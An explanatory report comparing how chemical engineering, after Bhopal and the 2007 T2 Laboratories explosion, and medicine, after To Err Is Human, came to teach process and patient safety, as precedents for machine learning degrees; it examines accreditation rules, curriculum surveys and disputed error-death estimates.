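# Safety teaching in chemical engineering and medicine as precedents for machine learning education

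## What accreditation, process safety and patient safety mean

Chemical engineering and medicine both teach safety as part of ordinary professional training, but the practice is fairly recent. Chemical engineering adopted it after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in India and killed thousands of people. The health professions did so after *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 US Institute of Medicine report on deaths from medical error. Both fields are possible models for university programs in machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

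Whether chemical engineering and medicine are good models for machine learning education depends mostly on what made their programs adopt safety content and whether that cause exists in machine learning. An adoption mechanism is anything that leads programs to start teaching safety, such as a rule, an examination, free materials or trained staff. The mechanism matters because a department can easily copy a syllabus and later drop it. If an outside rule was the main reason chemical engineering programs adopted safety content, a machine learning department that copies their syllabus but faces no such rule may cut the material at its next curriculum review.

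### Process safety and patient safety

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from chemical processes. Personal (or occupational) safety means protecting workers against everyday injuries such as falls and cuts. A hard hat is personal safety equipment, while a pressure relief valve is process safety equipment. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-backed body that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) founded in 1985, defines a relief valve as one that opens when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high, lets fluid escape, and closes again once conditions return to normal. To size the valve, an engineer must calculate in advance how fast the worst plausible reaction would generate gas or vapor. If the valve is too small, the vessel can burst, and a hard hat would give a worker little protection. The calculation is chemical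 engineering, so there is a stronger case for teaching it in the degree than for teaching the use of hard hats.

CCPS's *What is “Process Safety”?* (2008), a one-page bulletin for plant workers, uses an analogy from Andrew Hopkins, a professor at the Australian National University. Airlines worry about baggage handlers straining their backs, but no airline thinks that fewer strained backs will make its flights safer. Similarly, a plant with an excellent injury record can still be close to an explosion, and the bulletin warns that injury rates and days lost from work may be poor indicators of process safety.

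Energy Safety Canada's *Process Safety vs. Personal Safety* quotes a definition from the Energy Institute, a professional body, that describes process safety as a blend of engineering and management skills. The management side includes deciding who may approve a change to the equipment and making sure someone tests the alarms.

Patient safety means preventing harm to patients that comes from care itself and not from their illness. *Patient safety* (2023), a World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet, gives a slightly weaker definition: no preventable harm, and a risk of unnecessary harm that is reduced to an acceptable minimum. Patient safety differs from clinical skill, because a surgeon can perform a knee replacement faultlessly but on the wrong knee if the team doesn't properly confirm which patient is on the table and which leg needs the operation. WHO cites a count by the Joint Commission,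 which accredits US hospitals, in which 409 of 3,326 serious incidents between 2014 and 2017 involved patient identification.

WHO attributes most harmful mistakes to failures of systems and processes that lead staff into error, though it accepts that individuals can also be negligent. A medical school that takes this view has to teach students to examine handovers, labels and checklists as well as their own technique, and those topics do not clearly belong in a course on anatomy or pharmacology.

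### Who decides what a degree contains

In a US university the faculty design the degree. Accreditors, licensing bodies and employers can all push them, with very different amounts of force.

Accreditation is a periodic outside review that certifies that a degree or training program meets published criteria. For engineering and computing, the accreditor is ABET, a US-based federation of professional societies. According to ABET's *What Is Accreditation?*, accreditation is voluntary in the United States, and the reviewers are volunteer experts from universities and industry. The process typically takes 18 months. Under ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027* (2026), ABET reviews a program only when the institution asks in writing, the criteria are minimum standards, and ABET does not rank accredited programs.

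ABET has general criteria for all programs at a given degree level and program criteria for individual disciplines. The title of the degree determines which program criteria a department must satisfy. A professional society takes the lead in writing them, and for chemical engineering this is AIChE. Program criteria can cover only curricular topics and faculty qualifications. The chemical engineering criteria now include a phrase about the hazards of chemical processes.

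A rule of this kind gives the faculty a lot of freedom in how they teach the required subjects. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) lists subject areas but states that the requirements "do not prescribe specific courses", and it requires the faculty to have enough authority to guide the program. Departments have used that freedom to teach process safety in different ways. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) surveyed chemical engineering programs at 95 institutions in the United States and Canada. Among respondents, 46% taught process safety only by spreading it across other courses, 22% relied on a single required course, and another 22% did both.

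Licensing bodies have more power because they control who may work. In US medicine, these bodies are the state medical boards. According to *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), every board requires doctors to earn a medical degree, then complete at least one year of hospital training, and pass a national examination. A medical school could not ignore that examination for long, because its graduates would be unable to practice. US states also license engineers, but many chemical engineers in industry never need a license.

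Employers have the weakest formal role, but they sometimes have strong informal influence. ABET requires each program to consult its "constituencies" about its educational objectives, and the program decides who these are, which can include employers. Specialty certification for doctors is an example of informal influence. No state requires it, but hospitals often want it before they let a doctor treat patients there, and most US physicians have it.

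### How the three fields train people

A chemical engineer needs only a bachelor's degree, which usually takes four years. ABET requires at least 30 credit hours of mathematics and basic science, at least 45 of engineering topics, and a major design project. Students do the project in their final year, in a capstone design course where they design a complete system. A graduate can go straight to work in a plant, and the employer has to teach any process safety that the degree left out.

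Physician training takes much longer, between seven and 15 years according to *The Road to Becoming a Doctor*, an overview from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Medical school usually takes four years. Residency, which is supervised hospital training, then takes three to seven years, depending on the specialty. Some doctors add a fellowship of one to three years in a narrower field. Doctors must have a state license. Certification by one of 24 specialty boards is voluntary but widely expected.

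Separate bodies oversee each stage of a doctor's training. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education accredits schools that grant the MD, and another body accredits osteopathic schools, which grant the DO. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residencies. Someone who wants every new doctor to know about patient safety can therefore press for it at several stages. If medical schools neglect the topic, residencies can still teach it or an examination can test it. Residents also train in working hospitals, where they see every day whether senior colleagues follow the safety rules.

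Machine learning has no standard path. Some universities offer a named degree. The University of Maryland announced two in June 2026 (*UMD to Launch 2 Bachelor's Degrees Exploring Technical, Human Dimensions of AI*, 2026), and the Rochester Institute of Technology started a Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence that fall (RIT, 2026). Many other students take a sequence of machine learning courses within a computer science or statistics degree. The field has no counterpart to residency or the medical license. ABET has been preparing program criteria for artificial intelligence and machine learning degrees, which CSAB (2026), a computing society within ABET, expected to take effect in fall 2027. For now, the decision rests mainly with faculty and, less directly, with the companies that hire their students.

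### Timeline, 1984 to 2025

Most of the dates for chemical engineering events come from Ford and colleagues. The dates for medicine come mainly from ACGME's *Competency-Based Medical Education* (2025) and *Patient safety education in undergraduate medical education through a global lens* (Aldardeir, Abdullah and Jones, 2025), a review of the teaching literature.

- 1984: Toxic gas escapes from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India.
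- 1985: AIChE founds CCPS.
- 1990: Daniel Crowl and Joseph Louvar publish a process safety textbook for undergraduates.
- 1992: CCPS starts Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE), which supplies teaching modules to universities.
- 1997: ABET gives institutions more flexibility in their curricula.
- 1999: The Institute of Medicine publishes *To Err Is Human*.
- 1999: ACGME approves six core competencies for residents.
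- 2001: ACGME launches its Outcome Project, which ties accreditation to what residents can do.
- 2007: An explosion destroys the T2 Laboratories chemical plant in Florida.
- 2009: The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) recommends that AIChE and ABET add reactive hazards to the undergraduate curriculum.
- 2011: ABET adds process hazards to the program criteria for chemical engineering.
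- 2011: WHO publishes a patient safety curriculum guide for all health professions.
- 2012: ACGME begins its Clinical Learning Environment Review (CLER), a program of hospital visits.
- 2013: The first specialties adopt ACGME's Milestones, which describe stages of a resident's progress.
- 2025: ACGME ends the CLER program.

### Content offered, content learned, harm reduced

Including safety content in a program does not guarantee that students learn it, and learning it does not guarantee that less harm occurs. People often cite evidence for one of these three outcomes as if it proved another.

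In a 2022 survey that Ford and colleagues summarize, 97% of responding chemical engineering departments covered process safety in the capstone design course. Yet in a 2021 survey of readers of AIChE's magazine, 77% felt that they had not received an adequate process safety education as undergraduates, and 40% reported receiving none. These figures are compatible because the departments described current courses, while the readers had graduated over several decades. Recent graduates may well be better off, but the survey doesn't show whether they are, because nobody broke down the answers by year of graduation.

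The 97% comes from instructors who reported that the topic appears in a course, and the 77% from engineers' opinions of their own schooling, so neither figure measures learning. In 2023, Ford and colleagues asked faculty what level of understanding they expected of students across 19 learning outcomes, but did not test the students.

The usual scale for sorting such evidence is the Kirkpatrick model. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels™*, trace it to four articles on workplace training that Donald Kirkpatrick began publishing in November 1959. The current definitions, from Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2018), run roughly as follows:

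- Level 1, reaction: participants find the training engaging and relevant to their jobs.
- Level 2, learning: they acquire the intended knowledge, skills and attitudes.
- Level 3, behavior: they apply what they learned when they are back at work.
- Level 4, results: the outcomes that the training aimed at actually occur.

For a course on confirming a patient's identity before surgery, a feedback form would measure reaction, and a test before and after the course would measure learning (*Curriculum and program evaluation in medical education* suggests the same two measures for a course in clinical skills). To measure behavior, an observer in the operating room would have to count how often the team makes the check. To measure results, the hospital would have to count operations on the wrong patient or the wrong side. A survey of how many programs teach safety does not reach even level 1, because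 it records only whether a course exists.

Medical education has plenty of evidence at the bottom of this scale and very little at the top. Aldardeir and colleagues cite a survey of adoption, in which the share of North American medical schools with a formal patient safety curriculum rose from 12% in 2006 to 45.6% in 2012. They then reviewed 28 studies of patient safety teaching for medical students, published between 2013 and 2023, and found that none reached Kirkpatrick level 4.

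Part of the reason is that students who have not yet started clinical work have no patients whose outcomes a researcher could count. Some reviewers have responded by loosening the definitions. *The Forgotten Student*, a review of generative AI in medical education, widens level 4 to include "pedagogical grounding" as well as patient outcomes, so a study that scores a 4 there may have measured nothing about patients.

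*Analysing synthesis of evidence in a systematic review in health professions education* notes criticism of reading the levels as a chain, in which good results at level 2 count as partial evidence for level 4. A resident may know exactly how to report an error but stay silent because the senior surgeon dislikes reports. The paper also notes criticism of treating a higher level as automatically more valuable.

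Even a true level 4 result can be hard to credit to teaching. Kirkpatrick Partners define results as the outcomes of both the training and the "support and accountability package" around it. If a hospital trains its surgeons, introduces a checklist and starts auditing compliance in the same year, a fall in wrong-site operations can't be credited to the training alone.

The effect of safety teaching on harm is harder to measure in chemical engineering than in medicine. WHO estimates that around one in ten patients is harmed in health care, which is often enough to count. Major explosions are rare, and the graduates of any one department go to work at many different plants. Companies record plenty of data on injury rates, but these mostly measure personal safety rather than process safety.

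## The Bhopal disaster and To Err Is Human as triggers

On the evening of December 2, 1984, a large amount of water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the US company Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary. The tank held methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic and highly reactive chemical used to make the pesticides. According to AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024), the water reacted with the MIC and gave off heat, and the tank produced gas faster as it grew hotter. Nobody noticed until shortly after midnight, when the tank's relief valve opened. The valve worked as designed, but it discharged 28 tons of MIC into the air over the next two hours, and the gas settled on a crowded district where people were asleep.

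Nobody knows exactly how many people died. The 2024 article estimates 5,000 deaths within 48 hours, up to 20,000 including later deaths from the effects of the gas, and almost 500,000 injuries. AIChE's *CCPS Celebrates 40 Years at Global Congress on Process Safety* (2025) reports more than 3,000 deaths and over 100,000 injuries.

### An industry alliance with an interest in teaching

In February 1985, leaders of the chemical industry asked AIChE to run a joint effort to eliminate catastrophic accidents, and AIChE founded CCPS the following month. Hendershot's *History of Process Safety and Loss Prevention* describes it as an industry alliance for sharing expertise. CCPS published its first book, a guide to evaluating hazards, soon afterwards.

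Education was an early aim of CCPS, though probably not the main one. Berger, in *Preventing Accidents through Experience Based Learning*, lists what the industry leaders wanted, mostly better technology, better management and a central source of information. But Oklahoma State University (2022), announcing a lecture by the textbook author Daniel Crowl, called better undergraduate teaching an "important charter activity" of CCPS. Crowl's co-author Louvar (2009), in *Safety and chemical engineering education*, also dates the center's education work to 1985.

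Companies could have responded to plant accidents by training their own staff. The accidents led to demands on universities partly because they discredited the assumption that a degree already gave engineers what they needed to work safely. In The Chemical Engineer's *Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center*, an engineer recalls an education and early career with almost no process safety in them. People presumed that if an engineer was knowledgeable and conscientious, "safety followed automatically", so they had no reason to teach it separately. The engineer stopped believing this after a later accident, and at first wanted little more than better university teaching. A call for proposals from universities followed, and the resulting center opened at Texas A&M University in 1995.

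### How the Institute of Medicine reached 44,000 to 98,000 deaths

The trigger in medicine, which had no single accident on the scale of Bhopal, was a statistic. *To Err Is Human* (2000), an Institute of Medicine report that first appeared in November 1999, estimated that between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans die in hospitals each year from medical errors. Even the lower figure exceeded the 43,458 deaths from motor vehicle accidents.

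The committee extrapolated its estimate of these deaths from two studies in which reviewers read samples of hospital records and looked for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care and not by the patient's illness. An adverse event counts as preventable if it resulted from an error. The larger study, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, covered New York hospitals in 1984. Because nobody knew whether New York was typical, Thomas, Studdert and colleagues then used similar methods in Utah and Colorado (*Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care*, 2000).

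One can estimate national deaths from preventable adverse events by multiplying the 33.6 million US hospital admissions in 1997 by the share of admissions that involve an adverse event, the share of adverse events that end in death, and the share that are preventable. The table uses the shares that the Institute of Medicine reported.

| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | more than 30,000 | 15,000 |
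| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that ended in death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events that were preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Preventable deaths, if multiplied out | about 98,000 | about 34,000 |
| Committee's figure | 98,000 | 44,000 |

Multiplying the New York rates gives the upper figure, but multiplying the Colorado and Utah rates gives a total 10,000 below the lower one. This calculation assumes that fatal adverse events are preventable as often as other adverse events. The total would reach 44,000 only if about 68% of the fatal events in Colorado and Utah were preventable, instead of 53%. The reviewers may have found this, but the committee did not show its calculation.

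### The dispute over the estimate

Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, tried to trace the figures through the published literature but could not confirm them. They accepted that 2.9% to 3.7% of admissions involve an adverse event. They were less convinced that about half of these events are preventable, because the original studies had not defined "preventable" or formally tested whether reviewers agreed about it. They judged the number of preventable deaths the least well supported figure and could not establish how the committee had arrived at 44,000.

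The reviewers' judgments are a serious weakness. In *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, Studdert, Brennan and Thomas (2000), who ran the Utah and Colorado study, mention that Australian investigators using very similar methods found adverse events in over 15% of admissions, about four times the New York rate. Australian hospitals are unlikely to be four times as dangerous, so much of the difference probably comes from how reviewers applied the definitions.

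A second criticism was that very sick patients often die, so a death after an error may not have been caused by it. Clement McDonald and two colleagues at Indiana University argued in the medical journal JAMA in July 2000 that the studies had never separated deaths caused by errors from deaths that only followed them. CBS News reported that they suspected the true toll was very small. The three researchers compared patients who had suffered adverse events with all the patients whose records the Harvard reviewers had examined in detail, to see how many extra deaths there were.

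Lucian Leape, who had worked on both the Harvard study and the Institute of Medicine report, replied in the same issue with *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*. He objected that this was the wrong comparison group. The Harvard team had picked those records because they met at least one screening criterion, and one of the criteria was death, so the group's death rate was bound to be high. If death had been the only criterion, everyone in the comparison group would have been dead, and adverse events could never have appeared to raise the death rate.

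Leape also argued that record reviews undercount errors, because staff don't write down every error and some are never discovered. He conceded that the study could not measure excess deaths, and that reviewers who know a patient died are more likely to blame the care. These biases work in opposite directions, and he did not show that they cancel out.

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer raised the next challenge by having doctors review 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors*, the reviewers estimated that with optimal care, 6% of the patients would have left the hospital alive, but only 0.5% would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, Leape (2001) pointed out that 6% of 111 is about seven patients, all from a group of elderly veterans who don't represent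 the country. He also noted that 6% is close to the Harvard study's 8%. The two sides therefore disagreed less about how often errors kill than about whether to count the deaths of patients who had only weeks to live, which Leape thought it indefensible to discount.

Later estimates have not settled the matter. *A new, evidence-based estimate of patient harms associated with hospital care* (2013) gives a lower limit of 210,000 deaths a year, based on four small studies. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues concluded that the usual estimates were too high, but they extrapolated from hospitals in Canada and Europe, according to Medical Xpress' *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows* (2020).

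The uncertainty probably made little difference to education. Congress began hearings within two weeks of the report's release, months before the main criticisms appeared in print. Some critics also supported the committee's broader message. In *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report*, Sox told Relias Media that even 4,400 deaths would be too many, and that the committee had argued convincingly that errors usually come from system failures.

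### What the committee asked of the professions

That message contradicted medicine's version of the belief that competence guarantees safety. Leape wrote in 2001 that most doctors had learned to see an error as carelessness or a lack of effort. On that view, the remedy is better or more diligent doctors, and there is little reason to teach how systems fail.

*To Err Is Human* directed its main educational recommendation at professional societies and licensing bodies. It asked each society to set up a permanent safety committee to write a patient safety curriculum and encourage its adoption into training and certification requirements. It asked licensing bodies to re-examine doctors and nurses periodically, partly on their knowledge of safety practices. Re-examination was a much more demanding request because it would have applied to people already in practice.

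The committee also asked Congress to create a federal Center for Patient Safety, with funding of $30 million to $35 million a year at first and eventually at least $100 million a year. The committee's minimum acceptable goal was a 50% reduction in errors over five years.

### How long the curriculum took to change

Chemical engineering departments were slow to respond to Bhopal. AIChE surveyed them about their courses from 1965 to 1993, and Ford and colleagues found that the questionnaires "asked very little about process safety". The first clear signs of interest came in 1990 and 1991, when faculty asked for safety as an extra textbook topic in two core subjects. The surveys are weak evidence about what departments taught, because departments could have taught safety without the surveys recording it. But they suggest that the people who wrote them didn't consider process safety a standard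 part of the degree.

The Texas A&M center collected better data in its own survey in 2006, 22 years after Bhopal. Of the 102 departments that responded, 21% required a process safety course. By 2023, the share was about 44%. ABET introduced its accreditation rule in 2011, 27 years after the disaster.

Medicine seems to have moved faster. In the survey that Aldardeir and colleagues cite, 45.6% of medical schools had a formal patient safety curriculum by 2012, which was 13 years after *To Err Is Human*. Chemical engineering took 39 years after Bhopal to reach a similar level. The comparison somewhat overstates medicine's lead, because a formal curriculum can be much smaller than a required course, and the chemical engineering figure leaves out departments that spread safety across other courses.

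Tsimtsiou, Pagkozidis and colleagues (2025), in *What Do We Know About Contemporary Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Training*, cite a review that found 27 safety and quality curricula for residents published from 2000 to 2009. They credit a second Institute of Medicine report, *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), with persuading people that the subject belonged in medical education. WHO published its first patient safety curriculum guide for medical schools in 2009.

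One reason for the difference may be that ACGME could build on the competencies for residents it had approved in 1999, the year To Err Is Human was published. Chemical engineering had no such requirement for process safety.

### Whether disasters drive curricula

Disasters alone do not seem to have been enough to change what universities taught. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. AIChE's course surveys of 1975 and 1980 asked about "stability" in process control and about environmental electives, but Ford and colleagues report nothing in them about process safety.

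US chemical engineers were already discussing safety before Bhopal. Hendershot describes annual AIChE meetings on the safety of ammonia plants from the early 1950s and a loss prevention symposium from 1967, which led to a Safety and Health Division. These served people working in industry, but after Bhopal there was an organization with company backing whose aims included undergraduate teaching.

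However, Bhopal also killed at least a hundred times as many people as Flixborough, and it involved a US company. It might have changed teaching for those reasons alone, so we can't tell from the two accidents how much the organization mattered.

Medicine offers a better test, because similar findings about hospital injuries came out three times and drew very different responses. California's medical and hospital associations commissioned the first study, a review of nearly 21,000 records, in the late 1970s during a surge in malpractice lawsuits. According to Studdert and colleagues, it found injuries from care in about 4.6% of hospital stays, which implied that injuries far outnumbered claims. The associations shelved the study, apart from a brief technical summary and an in-house document.

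The second was the Harvard study, published in 1991, which estimated that medical injuries contributed to about 13,000 deaths in New York in one year. Newspapers covered it, and Studdert and colleagues believe the attention helped start research on medical error. But according to an excerpt from a book on medical error (AlterNet's *Killer Care*), the study soon "fell from sight", perhaps because it gave no national total.

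The third was *To Err Is Human*, whose upper estimate rested on the same New York data, by then 15 years old. This time Congress held hearings and the president ordered a study of how to carry out the recommendations. The evidence on New York hospitals had not changed since 1991, but the committee added a national figure, the standing of the Institute of Medicine, and a list of bodies that should act.

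This comparison is confounded too. The committee opened its report with patients whose cases had already made headlines, such as Betsy Lehman, a *Boston Globe* health reporter who died from a chemotherapy overdose. The public may also have been more receptive in 1999. Still, the California study suggests that a shocking finding can go unnoticed if the organization that owns it doesn't want to publicize it, and the Harvard study suggests that publicity alone may produce research without much teaching.

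The long delay in chemical engineering after 1985 is at least as informative as Flixborough. CCPS had expertise and industry support from the start, and by 1992 it was supplying universities with teaching modules. But it could not decide what a degree covered, and most departments still had no required safety course in 2006. ABET could influence degree content through its program criteria, but it added process hazards to them only after another fatal explosion, at T2 Laboratories in 2007, and a recommendation from a federal investigator.

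## From the T2 Laboratories explosion to a new accreditation rule

On December 19, 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, with 12 employees. The explosion killed four of them, including one of the company's two owners, and injured another 32 people, 28 of whom were members of the public working nearby. These figures come from the Chemical Safety Board's official investigation report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). Some accounts give fewer injuries because they count only people who went to the hospital. *T2 Laboratories Inc. Reactive Chemical Explosion*, the board's short summary of the case, gives 13.

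The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't fine companies or write regulations, so it could only recommend the curriculum change that followed.

### How the reactor overheated

T2 made a gasoline additive in batches, in a single 2,450-gallon reactor. In the first of three steps, an operator heated sodium metal with an organic compound called MCPD in a solvent called diglyme. Once the sodium melted, it reacted with the MCPD, giving off hydrogen and heat. The reaction produced enough heat to sustain itself, so the operator turned off the heating at about 300°F. At about 360°F, the operator started cooling the reactor by sending water into a jacket around it. The water boiled, and the steam carried heat away.

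This works only while the cooling removes heat at least as fast as the reaction produces it. Otherwise, the mixture gets hotter, which makes it react and release heat even faster. Chemical engineers call this a runaway reaction.

At 1:23 p.m. on the day of the accident, the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem. The reactor burst ten minutes later. The CSB did not establish which part had failed, but the cooling system had no backup, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe would have been enough to make it fail.

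A second reaction made the runaway much more violent. Above about 390°F, only 30 to 40 degrees hotter than normal operation, sodium also reacts with the diglyme. When the CSB had a laboratory repeat T2's recipe with about 50 grams of material, the second reaction raised the temperature by 2,340°F per minute and burst the test container.

T2's last protection was a rupture disk, which bursts at a set pressure and lets the contents escape. The disk was four inches wide and set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The pressure setting was a bigger flaw than the size. The CSB concluded that once the second reaction had begun, a relief device of any size set at 400 psi would probably have failed to save the reactor. A disk of the same size set at 75 psi would probably have worked, because it would have opened during the first reaction and let the liquids boil off, carrying away heat and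 unreacted chemicals. T2 had sized the disk for the hydrogen produced in normal operation, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone had considered a runaway reaction.

T2 had several chances to discover the problem. One owner, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter glass reactor but never heated them above 380°F, just below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. The small reactor needed no cooling and occasionally needed extra heat, which was misleading because small vessels lose heat through their walls much more easily than large ones. The production reactor had over 9,000 times the volume, so if it had been the same shape, it would have had only about one twenty-first as much wall area per liter.

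Three of the first ten production batches then overheated unexpectedly. T2 adjusted the recipe and continued production, and in 2005 it made the batches a third larger. A consultant had advised the company to do a HAZOP, a structured team review of what could go wrong in each part of a process, but the CSB found no evidence that T2 did one.

### Why the CSB turned to universities

The Chemical Safety Board found that the root cause was T2's failure to recognize the hazard. The board could still have called for stricter regulation. At the public meeting where it approved the report, an audience member suggested requiring companies to document a working backup system before starting production. The meeting transcript, *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), shows why the investigators chose a different approach.

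In 2002 the CSB had already asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, to cover more reactive chemicals in its process safety rules. That recommendation was still open seven years later. After the accident, OSHA tested the mixture from T2's first step and found that its existing rules did not apply to it. In a CSB study of 167 serious reactive incidents between 1980 and 2001, more than half also involved chemicals outside the main federal safety rules.

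Robert Hall, who led the investigation, told the board that the T2 case resembled several others. A small company outside the regulatory system had started using dangerous chemistry without knowing about the hazard. Hall's team wanted a way to reach such companies, and the CSB had not tried working through universities in its earlier investigations of reactive accidents.

The training of T2's staff gave this argument some support. The owner who died had a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and was active on his university's curriculum advisory board. The plant manager was also a chemical engineer, and in 2006 T2 hired two more to run the process. Yet according to the Chemical Safety Board, none of the employees understood that the reactor could explode catastrophically.

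But better degrees might not have prevented the accident. The company ignored its consultant's advice and continued after three batches had overheated, and a course on reactive hazards might not have changed that. The chemist who ran the laboratory tests would not have taken the course, because the rule covers only chemical engineering degrees.

The CSB cited the Texas A&M center's 2006 survey as evidence that universities were neglecting the subject. It said that only 11% of 180 departments required process safety education. Ford and colleagues report 21% of 102 departments from the same survey. Both percentages work out to about 20 departments, so the difference is almost certainly in the denominator. The lower figure comes from counting every department that did not reply as having no requirement, and the higher one from leaving those departments out. The true share was probably between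 the two.

That survey did not ask about reactive hazards. The CSB looked at a sample of curricula and judged their coverage of these hazards to be "limited at best". An AIChE survey of courses in reaction kinetics (how fast reactions proceed) found that in 2010, before the accreditation rule changed, 74% of responding departments covered safety and runaway reactions, though only 25% covered reactivity hazards. A runaway reaction destroyed T2, so many departments may already have taught something relevant. The figures don't show how much they taught, and a department could have counted a single lecture.

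### From a recommendation to a clause

In September 2009 the board voted to ask AIChE and ABET to work together to add "reactive hazard awareness" to the requirements for bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering. It also asked AIChE to promote its free online safety certificate to student members.

Neither organization had to comply, but AIChE responded quickly. ISHN's *Chemical engineers institute ready to bolster reactive chemical safety education for students* reported that AIChE officials planned to meet with ABET about the recommendation. AIChE had proposed changes by the following year, when a CSB employee gave a conference talk on the subject (Gunaratnam, in *CSB Recommendations From the T2 Laboratories Inc. Investigation*).

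AIChE could do this because it takes the lead in writing the program criteria for chemical engineering. Harding, Harding and Montagna write in *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* that AIChE's Education and Accreditation Committee worked with ABET on the change. They date the new wording to 2010, but the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness* (2012) says ABET approved it in October 2011.

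Even using the later date, the change took only about two years, much less time than OSHA had already spent on the 2002 recommendation. One likely reason is that the change was small. The criteria already required students to apply basic science to the design, analysis and control of chemical, physical and biological processes. AIChE added the phrase "including the hazards associated with these processes" to the end of that sentence.

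The phrase is broader than the CSB's request, covering fires, toxic releases and any other process hazard as well as dangerous reactions. AIChE may have chosen general wording because the same criteria apply to biochemical and biomolecular engineering degrees, where other hazards can matter more. It may also have been easier to extend an existing sentence than to write a separate requirement for one type of hazard.

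The CSB formally commended AIChE for exceeding its recommendation and said that the new criteria would require "proficiency" in all chemical process hazards. That overstates the clause, which requires a curriculum to include hazards but sets no level of proficiency. Because the clause does not mention reactivity, a department could teach fires and toxic releases, leave out runaway reactions, and still reasonably argue that it complies.

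The hazards phrase is unchanged in ABET's criteria for 2026-27, although the sentence around it is now shorter and refers only to "processes". In October 2025, ABET put out for comment a proposed revision that would keep the phrase and add a list of required engineering subjects, such as thermodynamics, reaction engineering and process control. The list does not include process safety. The revision would also require anyone teaching program-specific courses to have had recent training in how to teach, but not in safety. ABET was due to decide on the final text in fall 2026 and to apply it first in the 2027-28 reviews.

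In the United Kingdom, AIChE's counterpart, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, accredits degrees itself, so it can change its requirements for chemical engineering departments without a separate accreditor's approval.

### Whether departments changed their courses

Four surveys have asked departments whether they require a process safety course. Ford and colleagues ran the latest and compiled the results of the other three. The last column of the table converts their percentages into numbers of departments.

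| Year | Departments that responded | Required a process safety course | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 21 |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 29 |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 30 |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 42 |

The share roughly doubled from 2006 to 2023, and an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is much harder to connect the increase to the 2011 rule.

Between 2012 and 2014, just after the rule, the number of departments reporting a required safety course rose by only about one, from 29 to 30. The percentage seems to rise fastest in this period, but mostly because 25 fewer departments answered the survey. Departments that require a safety course have more reason to answer a survey about safety, so a lower response rate can make required courses look more common than they are.

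The smaller rise from 2006 to 2012 could easily be due to chance. If it was real, much of it probably began before the rule, because departments need time to design a course and find room for it in the degree. Some departments may have started early, since AIChE's proposal was public by 2010.

The share of departments offering an elective safety course was 24% in 2006 and 23% in 2012, then fell to 9% in 2014. The combined share for required and elective courses was nearly flat, at 45%, 50% and 46%. Departments may have made their existing electives compulsory. The rule would have given them a reason to, because an elective that many students skip is poor evidence that the curriculum includes hazards. If they did, the rule led more students to take safety courses without creating many new courses. However, the same caution about response rates applies, and different departments may have answered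 each time.

The 2023 survey is the most detailed of the four. It ran from February to May, and the organizers recruited departments through newsletters, a mailing list for department heads, and personal emails to colleagues. They received 104 responses and, after removing duplicates, had 96 usable ones from the 95 institutions.

Of the respondents, 54% taught process safety themselves. Such people know what their department does, but the recruitment probably attracted departments interested in the subject. Ford and colleagues also counted students. Departments known to require a course produced 34% of US chemical engineering graduates in 2022. This is a lower limit, since departments missing from the survey may also require one. Among the departments that took part, the 44% with a required course accounted for 59% of graduating seniors, because they tend to be larger.

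Courses on reaction kinetics are closer to what the CSB intended. In 2010, 25% of departments covered reactivity hazards in these courses, and in 2020, 68% of the courses covered them. The increase is weaker evidence that the rule worked than it seems, partly because the first figure is a share of departments and the second a share of courses. The 2010 survey also reported runaway reactions separately, at 74%. If instructors in 2020 counted runaway reactions as a reactivity hazard, coverage may hardly have changed.

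Coverage seems to have fallen in at least one subject. Safety, health and the environment was a topic in 64% of courses on material and energy balances in 2011, but in only 48% of first courses and 46% of second courses by 2021. Departments may have moved the material to later years, where it fits better. A rule that applies to the whole curriculum allows this, so a fall in one course does not mean that students learn less overall.

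The rule was one of several influences. From 1989 onward, faculty gained textbooks, workshops and industry-supplied teaching modules, and the CSB's own videos became popular in the classroom. None of the surveys compares departments subject to the rule with departments that were not. The rule probably helped, especially in making courses compulsory, but these data can't separate its effect from other influences.

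### What one clause can demand

The hazards clause does not specify a number of hours, a list of topics or a level of understanding. ABET's rules for other disciplines are sometimes much stricter. Architectural engineering programs must teach one of four areas to the design level, a second to the application level, and the other two to the comprehension level. Construction engineering programs must have at least one faculty member who has worked full-time in the industry with decision-making responsibilities. AIChE could have asked for something similar in process safety.

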